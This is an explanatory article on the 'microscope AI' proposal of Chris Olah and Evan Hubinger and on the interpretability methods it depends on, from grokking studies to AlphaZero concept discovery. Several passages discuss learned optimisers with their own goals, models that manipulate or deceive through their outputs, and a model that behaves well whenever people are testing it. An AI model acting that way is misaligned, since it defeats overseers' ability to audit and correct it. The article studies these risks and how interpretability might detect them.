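# Microscope AI: learning from what a model knows instead of letting it act

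## What is microscope AI, and why was it proposed?

Microscope AI is a proposal for learning from a powerful machine-learning model without having it give advice or take actions. Developers first train the model to predict some body of data. Researchers then study its internals to find out what it has learned, and people use the findings to make their own decisions. The proposal comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It grew out of the work of Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the idea down in 2019 and set it out as two steps in 2020.

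### What forms inside a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Hubinger explains in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020), that a loss function scores how well the network does on the training data, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent repeatedly shifts the parameters a little to improve the score. The result is a program that does its job but that no person wrote. Olah (2018) writes in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* that networks recognise images far more accurately than any program people write directly, yet nobody really knows how a network decides whether the dog in a picture is a retriever, a beagle or a German shepherd.

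A neural network works in layers, and each layer transforms the numbers that the previous one produced. Olah's essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015) illustrates this with two curves on a plane that no straight line can separate. The network has to classify points by which curve they came from. With only an input and an output layer, it can only draw a straight line, so it gets some points wrong. Adding a hidden layer warps the plane so that the curves are easier to tell apart. Olah calls each layer's version of the data a representation, which is the pattern of numbers, or activations, that encodes an input at that layer. An image of a handwritten digit starts as a list of 784 numbers, and in that form the ten digits are tangled together. After one hidden layer of a hundred units, they are much further apart.

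A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in its activations. Word embeddings supply the easiest examples. Here a network trained on some language task turns every word into a list of a couple of hundred numbers, and words with similar meanings end up near one another: cities in one region, food in another, body parts in a third. Differences between words carry meaning too. If v(word) is the list of numbers for a word, then approximately

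v(woman) − v(man) ≈ v(queen) − v(king),

so one direction in the space stands, roughly, for gender. No programmer put it there.

Olah then used that direction in a way that resembles the later proposal on a small scale. With word vectors trained on Wikipedia, he looked up which words lie furthest along it. The masculine end had words about the military, leadership and sport, and the feminine end had words about reproduction, romance and healthcare. The lists are a finding about how people write, obtained by looking inside a model of their writing, and don't help to build a better network. Olah expected a different list from news articles, and a very different one from nineteenth-century literature.

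A word embedding comes from a simple predictive model, which is trained to predict data such as the next word in a text or the next measurement in a series. An agent, by contrast, chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal, as a program does when it books a flight or steers a robot. The safety literature uses the terms "tools" and "oracles" for systems between the two, which answer a question and leave the action to the person who asked.

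### From a telescope to a microscope

*Visualizing Representations*, Olah's essay on visualisation and user interfaces, centres on a comparison with a telescope. Someone looking through a telescope learns a little about the instrument and a lot about the stars. Olah thought that a picture of a network's representations similarly teaches us as much about the data as about the network, perhaps more. He wrote that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on."

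His own examples support this unevenly. One was a map of Wikipedia, built from a network that had learned to predict which words occur in a paragraph. Sport took up a surprisingly large area of the map, which Olah traced to Wikipedia itself, where individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons each get their own article. Another example was a network that translated English into French by first compressing the whole English sentence into one list of numbers. When Olah plotted those lists, the sentences grouped themselves mostly by their first word. He suspected that the network most needed information about that word because it was about to produce the first French word. This grouping shows something about how the network works, but nothing about French. Olah allowed for such cases in his telescope comparison, where a scratch on the lens draws the eye away from the sky.

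Machine learning in 2015 mostly dealt with images, sounds and text, which people already understand. At the end of the essay, Olah expected it to move on to data that people do not understand. People could then use the models to understand that data, as he hoped, or leave whole domains to computers.

The link to safety came four years later. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) summarized what he had learned from long exchanges with Olah about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Olah commented that the summary was pretty accurate and gave others much of the credit. He said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who had written about using AI to extend human thought, had deeply influenced the idea, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term "microscope AI".

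According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah saw four ways in which looking inside networks could help with safety, which he listed in order of importance. The first was to inspect a model before release and throw it away if it had learned something dangerous. The second was to design models with an understanding of why they work, and the third was to give feedback on how a model reaches an answer, not only on the answer itself. The fourth was to build microscopes instead of agents. It bothered Olah that people in AI safety, who talked so much about avoiding a race to the bottom, had accepted that someone must build agents despite the dangers. He mostly agreed with their reason, which is that agents seem to be more competitive, but nobody has to build them. The alternative, microscope AI, is to train a predictive model on a lot of data, inspect it to find out what it has learned,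 and use those insights to inform whatever one wants to do in the world.

Olah liked to explain the difference with Google Translate. Translate is a tool in the sense above, because a user puts in a sentence and gets back a useful translation. To translate well, the network must encode a great deal about the vocabulary, grammar and idiom of two languages, but users see only the finished sentences. A microscope version would let people examine that linguistic knowledge directly. A linguist could use it to find out which distinctions the network draws, including ones that no grammar book lists. Both versions could use the same network, but the microscope version requires that people be able to read the network, which is much harder to achieve than a good translation.

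Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a two-step procedure and compared it with ten other proposals. The first step is to train a predictive model on the data one wants to understand, using transparency tools (methods for seeing what goes on inside a network) to verify that the model performs no optimisation. The second is to use the same kind of tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and to let that understanding guide human decisions.

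Optimisation here means searching through options for the one that best meets a goal. In the podcast, Hubinger illustrates this with two networks trained on mazes. One might learn rules of thumb about when to turn left or right, while the other might take in the whole maze, search through the possible paths and select the best. Hubinger and his co-authors call the second kind of model, which runs its own search towards its own goal, a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Gradient descent selects only for performance on the training data, so the model's goal may differ from the one its developers intended. Most safety plans try to ensure that a learned optimiser has the right goal, whereas microscope AI aims to have no learned optimiser at all, and Hubinger says to stop if the tools reveal one.

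The 2020 version is also stricter than the 2019 one about how the insights are used. In 2019 they could inform action either through a person or "in some automated way". In 2020 they guide human decision-making, and the stated goal is knowledge good enough to inform important decisions, in place of powerful systems that make the decisions themselves.

### Why a model that only predicts might be safer

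Part of the safety argument concerns training. In reply to a commenter, Olah confirmed he was assuming that agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of reward) are generally more dangerous than models trained only on data. He believed such agents raise a much wider range of accident concerns. According to a footnote in the 2019 post, agentic set-ups also seem much more prone to produce learned optimisers.

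Steven Byrnes, another participant in that discussion, thought the important safety feature was instead whether the model computes the consequences of its outputs. An agent has to do this, since a robot cannot vacuum a floor without predicting what its motor commands will do. An oracle might also do it. For example, an oracle built to choose whichever answer will most improve the user's beliefs is selecting its words for their effect on a listener, even though its purpose is kind. With a microscope, this selection can be absent. The model predicts its data, and people read its internal model of the world through a separately built interface, so training never favours one effect on the reader over another. Manipulation and deceit both work by choosing an output for its effect on somebody, so a model that never computes those effects would do neither.

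This argument requires that the model not act and that it not model the effects of its own outputs. Developers control the first condition, since they can choose not to connect the model to anything. The second depends on what training produces, which developers can't simply decide, so Hubinger's first step includes a check. Byrnes himself thought it an open question whether there is a safe way to train such a model, and Hubinger doubted that one can always tell predicting from optimising.

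Two other commenters argued over whether calling a system a microscope makes it any safer. Gurkenglas (a username) proposed that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, while a microscope simply builds an internal model of whatever it is shown. Ofer replied that a microscope also has to come out of some training process, and that a network trained on text looks very much as if it had an incentive to answer the question "what is the next word?" In his view, the difference is that people study a microscope's internals after training instead of using its outputs. Ofer seems to be right about this. A microscope and a chatbot can start from the same trained network, so not deploying the model removes the risks of deployment but not those of training. He concluded that people should make microscopes only with training procedures they already have reason to think safe, and should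 not train arbitrarily capable models just because they are called microscopes.

### Why Olah kept an idea he expected to lose

According to the 2019 post, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents and was mostly betting on his other three routes. A microscope gives a person more knowledge but leaves them to do the job that an agent would do itself. Hubinger also called performance perhaps the biggest uncertainty about the proposal.

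Olah had two reasons for not dropping microscope AI. First, he did not regard the path to agents as fixed. He thought it was the default largely because the people thinking about advanced AI saw it as the shortest path, and that much better transparency tools, or a change in what machine-learning researchers value, could open another. He had acted on this by founding *Distill*, a journal that gave academic credit for explaining models, while most venues rewarded record benchmark scores. Second, he thought that even if the field stayed as it was, a leading coalition of developers with very good interpretability tools and a large lead could stay with microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to work out how to make agents safe. This depends heavily on the lead, because a developer with rivals close behind would lose ground with every month spent studying a model instead of using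 it.

### A strong sense and a weak one

So far, microscope AI has meant a policy of building powerful models and studying them without deploying them. In this strong sense, microscopes replace agents, and the doubts about competitiveness apply in full. In a weaker sense, microscope AI is a research technique. Scientists look inside a trained model to learn about its subject, whether or not anyone else sells access to the same model. If a model predicts protein shapes or reads X-rays better than any method people have designed, it probably encodes something about proteins or disease that people have not yet noticed, and finding it would be worthwhile even if agents were everywhere.

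The weak sense is now accepted in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by their internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the prospect of discovery as a motive for the field, alongside scientific curiosity. A model trained on a hard task such as chess or Go may find solutions that its developers did not or could not anticipate, and recovering the mechanism can reveal them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) summarises the working assumptions behind such efforts: networks encode intermediate quantities in their activations as features, successive layers combine these features in structured "circuits", and the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can at some level understand. In one circuit described by Olah's team, image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then merge the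 two to recognise a dog whichever way it faces. The third assumption matters most for microscope AI, because people can learn from a model's algorithms only if they can understand them.

Microscope AI is sometimes confused with OpenAI's *Microscope*, a 2020 collection of pictures of what individual neurons in well-known vision models respond to. *Zoom In*, an article by Olah and colleagues from the same year, also uses a microscope metaphor, comparing pictures of a network's insides with Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, the book that recorded the first discovery of cells. In that comparison the network is the specimen, whereas in microscope AI it is the lens through which people study whatever the network learned about.

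Daniel Filan reviewed Hubinger's 2019 post about a year after it appeared. He found microscope AI intriguing but less convincing than Olah's other three uses, and he proposed a test for the weak sense. He pointed out that for a couple of years the public had had Go programs stronger than AlphaGo, the DeepMind system famous for beating top professionals. Players had copied these programs' corner openings and used their estimates of who was winning to review games, but all of that came from the programs' outputs. To his knowledge, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking at the internals, although some researchers had tried to visualise them. He could not say whether the method had failed or whether too few people had seriously tried it.

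## What would interpretability have to be able to do?

Whether Filan's Go example counts against the method depends on what the tools have to do, and that differs between Hubinger's two steps. The first step is to audit the network, which fails if it misses one dangerous thing. The second is to learn from the network, which can use the same tools but succeeds if it finds one true and useful thing.

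### Six requirements, from easier to harder

The simplest way to look for something in a network is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from the network's activations. A probe has to be trained on labelled examples, so it can find only what people were already looking for, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers. Probes may be enough for an auditor checking for known dangers, but Olah worried most about the dangers nobody had anticipated. In *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals that abergal and Nick_Beckstead (2021) posted for the funder Open Philanthropy, he argued that testing and human feedback should catch the problems people anticipate, and that reverse engineering is for the rest. His example was CLIP, a model that links images with text. Researchers going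 through its neurons found some that responded to race, religion, pregnancy or mental health, and one for Asian culture that raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Scientists who want to learn new concepts from a model depend on unlabelled features even more than auditors do, because people already have the concepts they can label.

Somebody then has to say what each feature stands for. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what these have in common, but they can easily read their own concepts into them. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to interpret directions inside BERT, a language model, from such examples. People gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. A rough description is sometimes enough for an auditor. An alarm that goes off both when a model recognises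 deception in a text and when the model itself deceives would still catch the model deceiving, though it would also raise false alarms. A scientist wants the description itself, so a wrong label leaves them with a wrong belief about proteins. Getting the description right takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, a combination that Sharkey and colleagues call rare in many fields.

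An explanation of a network should be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the network performs, and not just plausible. A probe cannot establish this because it may pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers intervene on the network's activations. For example, they run a language model on "the capital of France is", replace one internal activation with its value on "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This shows which components carry the difference between the prompts, but not which ones carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Auditors need such evidence before trying to remove a dangerous capability from a model. It also matters to scientists, because the main reason to trust a feature is that the network predicts well, and that reason holds only if the network uses the feature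 to predict.

People who want to act on what a model has learned need to know how its features depend on one another, which a list of features doesn't show. In Olah's call for proposals, a hypothetical auditor finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron. None of these neurons is alarming on its own, because the bias lies in the connections. Scientists need the connections too, because a list of features that predict a disease doesn't show what would happen if a doctor changed one of them. The network's connections can show how its prediction would change, though the patient might not change in the same way. Explanations of this kind also tend to hold on average. According to Sharkey and colleagues, work by Miller and others in 2024 implies that a circuit can approximate a model well over a whole dataset but poorly on any individual example. This is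 a bigger problem for auditors, who worry about unusual cases, than for scientists, who often want the average.

Auditing a network and learning from it differ most in how much it matters what the tools miss. An auditor wants to be able to say that no mechanism in the network would make it deliberately behave badly, which is a claim about the whole network. A weaker version, which researchers call enumerative safety, is to list all of a network's components and observe that none has to do with, say, biological weapons. Basic descriptions of the components might be enough for this, but the list has to be complete. A scientist who recovers only a tenth of a network's features has still learned something from them.

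Hubinger's audit needs to show, in particular, that the network runs no search of its own towards a goal. Such a search may be a property of how a large piece of computation is organised rather than a single feature, so detecting it would draw on everything above. Olah's call suggested looking at how language models pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. On one hypothesis, they do it by running a learned optimiser. If researchers understood the mechanism, they could either rule this out or warn that it is happening. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still listed whether such worries are valid among the questions that interpretability might help to settle. Protein biologists have no direct use for the answer, but if the model they study is powerful enough for a learned optimiser to be dangerous, they need somebody to have checked for one.

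### One small network, explained almost completely

For one very small network, researchers have come close to meeting most of these requirements. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, totals start again from 0 on reaching the modulus, much as the hours on a clock start again after twelve. The network had a single layer and trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The network had evidently found a method for adding without being given one.

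The method was trigonometry. The network places every number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network's first step turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Its middle part combines these according to two school identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

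The last step gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 is 2. With k = 1, each hour is worth 30°, so 8 is at 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 6 is at 180°, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum. This is the point at 60°, the position of 2, so the candidate 2 scores 1. But its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and with 113 numbers on the circle the closest candidates would score above 0.998. To widen the gap, the network adds the scores from several frequencies. With k = 5, each hour is worth 150°, and 2 again scores 1, but 1 and 3 now score −0.87. Over both frequencies, 2 has a total of 2, its neighbours have 0, and the best of the other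 candidates (0 and 4) have 1. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of the circles in several ways. If it is right, the matrix that turns the network's 512 neurons into scores should contain only a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, ten directions in all. Those ten reproduce the matrix with a remainder of under 0.55% of its size. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, perhaps because the remainder was left over from the network's earlier memorising. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than random guessing. Most single neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula at one frequency explained over 85% of the variation,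 and replacing the neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers trace how the ability developed. They went back over the training run and scored each earlier version of the network on its use of the five frequencies alone. That score began to improve between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on the unseen sums was still flat. An auditor would want such a warning in a case that matters, but the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to watch, and they could not predict when the jump would come. They also did the analysis largely by hand, on a network trained for one simple task.

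A complete explanation of one network also does not carry over to the next. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, varied the width and the attention strength of such networks and found that many use another algorithm. These networks average the two points on the circle, which gives the midpoint between them. For 8 and 6 the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 again. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) writes the resulting score as |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)). The extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, makes it possible to identify the algorithm. For 8 and 2, which lie opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the factor is 0 and this frequency contributes nothing to the answer. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling step by running every possible input through that part of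 the network, which doesn't explain how the network does the doubling. This check is easy with 12,769 inputs but infeasible for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

The two algorithms may also be the same algorithm when described at a higher level. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the neurons in both kinds of network respond to roughly evenly spaced groups of numbers. For example, a neuron active for a is also active for a + 4 and a − 4. Each group narrows down the answer, and the network outputs the number the groups have in common. This is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The lower-level and higher-level descriptions can both be true, so anyone learning from a network also has to choose a level at which to describe it.

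A structure may be visible only in certain coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes an earlier team that trained transformers on modular arithmetic, including multiplication, and reported that the networks used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Another team found discrete logarithms in the weights of networks that multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the clock method for addition also works for multiplication once each number is replaced by its discrete logarithm. The pattern is hard to see without this relabeling.

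There is some evidence of equally tidy mechanisms in models that people use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model reuses the base-10 addition mechanism it has for ordinary sums and for calculations with weekdays and hours.

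### Dictionaries for larger networks

Interpreting a large language model one neuron at a time soon fails, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. An auditor looking for bias would find something like a "wheel/female/tree" neuron that excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, rather than a "female" neuron that excites a "nurse" neuron. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once.

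A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

Here W, b, c and the directions are what training adjusts. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most of the strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ can be exactly zero. In its basic form, with every direction held at length 1, training minimises

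‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction of x, the sum penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the relative weight of the two penalties. The objective uses no human labels, so the method can find features that nobody had thought to look for.

The sparsity penalty also distorts what the method finds. Suppose the dictionary has one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for the word "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant", but the loss is lower if the elephant feature also encodes the first letter and the "e" feature stays inactive. The "e" feature then represents words that begin with "e", except "elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption, and anyone relying on the feature's short label will miss the exception.

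To find out how much a dictionary captures, researchers substitute its reconstructions for the real activations and measure how much worse the model performs. In 2024 OpenAI researchers tested GPT-4 this way with a dictionary of 16 million features. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Makelov and colleagues found that the much smaller GPT-2 lost 10% of its performance with dictionaries trained on data for the task at hand and 40% with dictionaries trained on general text. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the error from the original activations, so the dictionaries may be leaving out something systematic. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they take more computing power to train, and in the limit a dictionary has one entry for every data point and explains nothing. These tests help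 an auditor estimate how much a dictionary misses, but not identify what it misses.

Dictionaries are also not unique. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the science of training, cite evidence that sparse autoencoders with different random starting points can learn different features. A scientist can still use a feature that appears in only one dictionary if it passes tests outside the model. But it is harder to claim a complete inventory of the model's features when another training run could produce a different one.

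### From features to mechanisms

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder, which also uses a sparse dictionary, is meant to capture that computation. It learns to produce a layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer. Its features read from earlier activations and write to later ones, which lets researchers calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, where a feature for the player in one layer and a feature for sport in another may together produce a feature for talk about basketball.

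An attribution graph maps these contributions for a single prompt. Its points are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible next words, and arrows between them show the size of each contribution. Other points stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin, and swapping the Texas features for Californian ones made the model answer Sacramento. This comes close to what a scientist would want, a chain of intermediate steps and a test of what happens when one of them changes.

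The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even they cover only part of what the model computes. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model attends to, so they cannot explain why it attends to them. A person needed hours to read the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. A scientist with one good question can spend that time, but the method is far too slow for auditing a model that answers millions of prompts.

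People cannot read 16 million features either, so researchers use AI to label them. A language model writes a description of each feature based on the texts that activate it most. A model or a person then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and the description is scored on the accuracy of those predictions. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Sparse features are a better target than neurons because they mix fewer meanings, but the procedure still relies on strongly activating examples and can be misled by them. A further problem for microscope AI is that a labeller trained on human writing will tend to describe features in terms people already use, and those terms may fit badly with the features a scientist most wants. Sharkey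 and colleagues expected that fully automating the current methods would still not produce satisfactory explanations.

### Full reverse engineering or narrower goals

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. A plain linear probe did almost perfectly, and detectors built from a few sparse features did clearly worse, so the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. One possible reason for the gap is that an autoencoder's dictionary of learned features may not include the concept being sought. Kissane and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally have no good feature for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat transcripts do.

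The DeepMind result bears more on auditing than on learning. Probes work best for concepts that people already have and can label, such as harmful intent, and a scientist looking for an unknown concept cannot train a probe for it. A 2024 finding by Kantamneni and colleagues is more encouraging for discovering unknown concepts. On a standard test of whether English sentences are grammatical, a single sparse feature was more accurate than the test's official labels.

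*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, gave up complete reverse engineering as the main aim. Nanda had reverse-engineered the addition network and by now led the DeepMind team. The paper proposed starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for the real problem. A good deal of evidence supported this approach. Sharkey and colleagues had already noted that interpretability had produced few tools that make the most advanced systems safer in practice. Critics complained that researchers often left out comparisons with simpler methods, and that insisting on an explanation ruled out other ways of solving the problem.

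The argument for the ambitious aim is that it could reveal problems nobody has thought to test for. Olah compared a network's parameters to a program in machine code. Programmers catch unforeseen faults in ordinary software largely by reading the code, and a score on a chosen task cannot replace that. Olah's call for proposals also defined "fully reverse engineer" in ways researchers can check. They might explain every neuron from the neurons before it, account for every parameter, or rebuild the network by hand from their theory without consulting the original. By 2021, researchers had roughly managed all three for the part of an image network that detects curves, which has about 50,000 parameters. They had reverse engineered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, the best-understood whole network. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the aim again in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*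 (2025), arguing that an understanding of mechanisms is more likely to hold up in situations nobody has tested.

Gao had also tried to make the job easier by training networks that are readable from the start. Earlier attempts had mostly reduced performance too much, and superposition often returned. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced all but roughly one in a thousand of a small transformer's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks on computer code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about sixteen times smaller than in ordinary networks that did equally well. In the simplest cases the researchers could follow the entire computation. But such a model needs roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much computing power as an ordinary one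 of equal ability, so a microscope built this way would be limited to much weaker models than the ones whose knowledge people want.

Biderman and colleagues object that both camps usually study finished networks. Most circuits researchers examine a single model, often a single saved copy, to learn what it computes rather than why training produced that computation. The history could matter a great deal to an auditor, since a developer who knows how a dangerous mechanism forms can stop it from forming.

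Which side is right matters less for the weak sense of microscope AI than for the strong one. A scientist can use any method that leads to a new regularity, as long as experiments then confirm it, even if the other 90% of the network remains unexplained. Hubinger's audit can't rely on such partial understanding, because it has to rule out a learned optimiser in a large model, possibly one that behaves well whenever people are testing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves it unclear whether current methods are suitable, let alone sufficient, for the kinds of failure that tests of behaviour miss.

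## Can the concepts of a superhuman chess program be taught to grandmasters?

Filan wanted to know whether anyone had learned something new about a game by looking inside a program that plays it. Chess is a good test because people have written down what they know about it for centuries, which gives researchers some basis for judging what is new, and because a player who has learned something ought to find better moves. The most direct attempt used DeepMind's AlphaZero.

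AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the games' results. Because AlphaZero picks moves to win, it is an agent, not the kind of model Hubinger's proposal calls for. His safety argument doesn't cover it, but people can still try to learn from its internals.

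### Human ideas in a network that never saw a human game

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people already had. They scored positions from 100,000 human games for many concepts. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from the handwritten evaluation formulas of the chess engine Stockfish 8. For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on AlphaZero's activations, layer by layer and at many stages of training.

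The probes recovered many of the concepts. They generally did badly on the raw encoding of the board and on an untrained network, so training had made the concepts readable. The researchers also tried to reproduce AlphaZero's estimate of the outcome using only the difference in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the resulting piece values settled close to the conventional ones, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns.

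Probes don't show whether AlphaZero uses these concepts to choose its moves, but a bigger problem for anyone hoping to learn something new is that the human concepts did not account for much of what the later layers compute. For most concepts, probe accuracy rose over roughly the first ten of the network's twenty blocks of layers and then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later blocks either select the move or compute things not on their list of concepts. When they split the activations into factors without human labels, most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early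 layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%.

McGrath and colleagues also trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, many players today consider two of Black's replies equally good. One run gave 89% of its probability to the first reply, and another gave 93% to the second. Some of a network's preferences therefore depend on the particular training run and are weak evidence of which moves are better.

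### Looking for concepts that people lack

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether researchers could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Five of them took up the question with Lisa Schut as first author in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint in 2023. They write M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge. Most interpretability research studies the overlap, M∩H, but they looked for M−H, which they call machine-unique knowledge. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. They set aside the advantage a program gets simply from calculating more than people do.

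The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because teaching it to somebody helps them solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing superfluous. They represent it as a concept vector, a direction v in the activations of one layer. This assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly, and the researchers accept that they may miss some that it encodes in other ways.

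They narrowed the search in two ways. First, they kept only positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means the stronger one would score about 61% against the other, so the disagreements should involve things AlphaZero learned late. Second, they chose layers by passing positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counting how many independent directions the activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the human positions spanned slightly more as raw input (730 against 728). The layer that produces the move probabilities showed a similar gap.

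The method then compares lines of play. In each position, the search settles on one continuation after considering others that it rates lower. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations at the same depth in a worse line that starts at move j. The researchers solve

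minimise ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t ≤ T and every j ≤ T − 5

where T is the length of the chosen line. Stopping the branches at T − 5 keeps the worse lines long enough to compare. For a concept that the chosen line avoids, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality points the other way. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most entries of v to exactly zero, which is how the researchers make the concept minimal. On their own, the inequalities would also allow v = 0, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides.

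Suppose a layer had only three numbers, with activations (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 3) on a worse one. With a minimum gap of 1, the condition becomes 4v₂ − 2v₃ ≥ 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (0, ¼, 0), which uses only the second number, where the two lines differ most. In practice, each comparison adds another inequality, and a direction that satisfies all of them is less likely to do so by coincidence.

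### Two filters

This procedure produces many vectors, some of which stand for familiar ideas or fit only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried teaching them to another network. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are other positions where the chosen line scores higher along the vector than a worse line does. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

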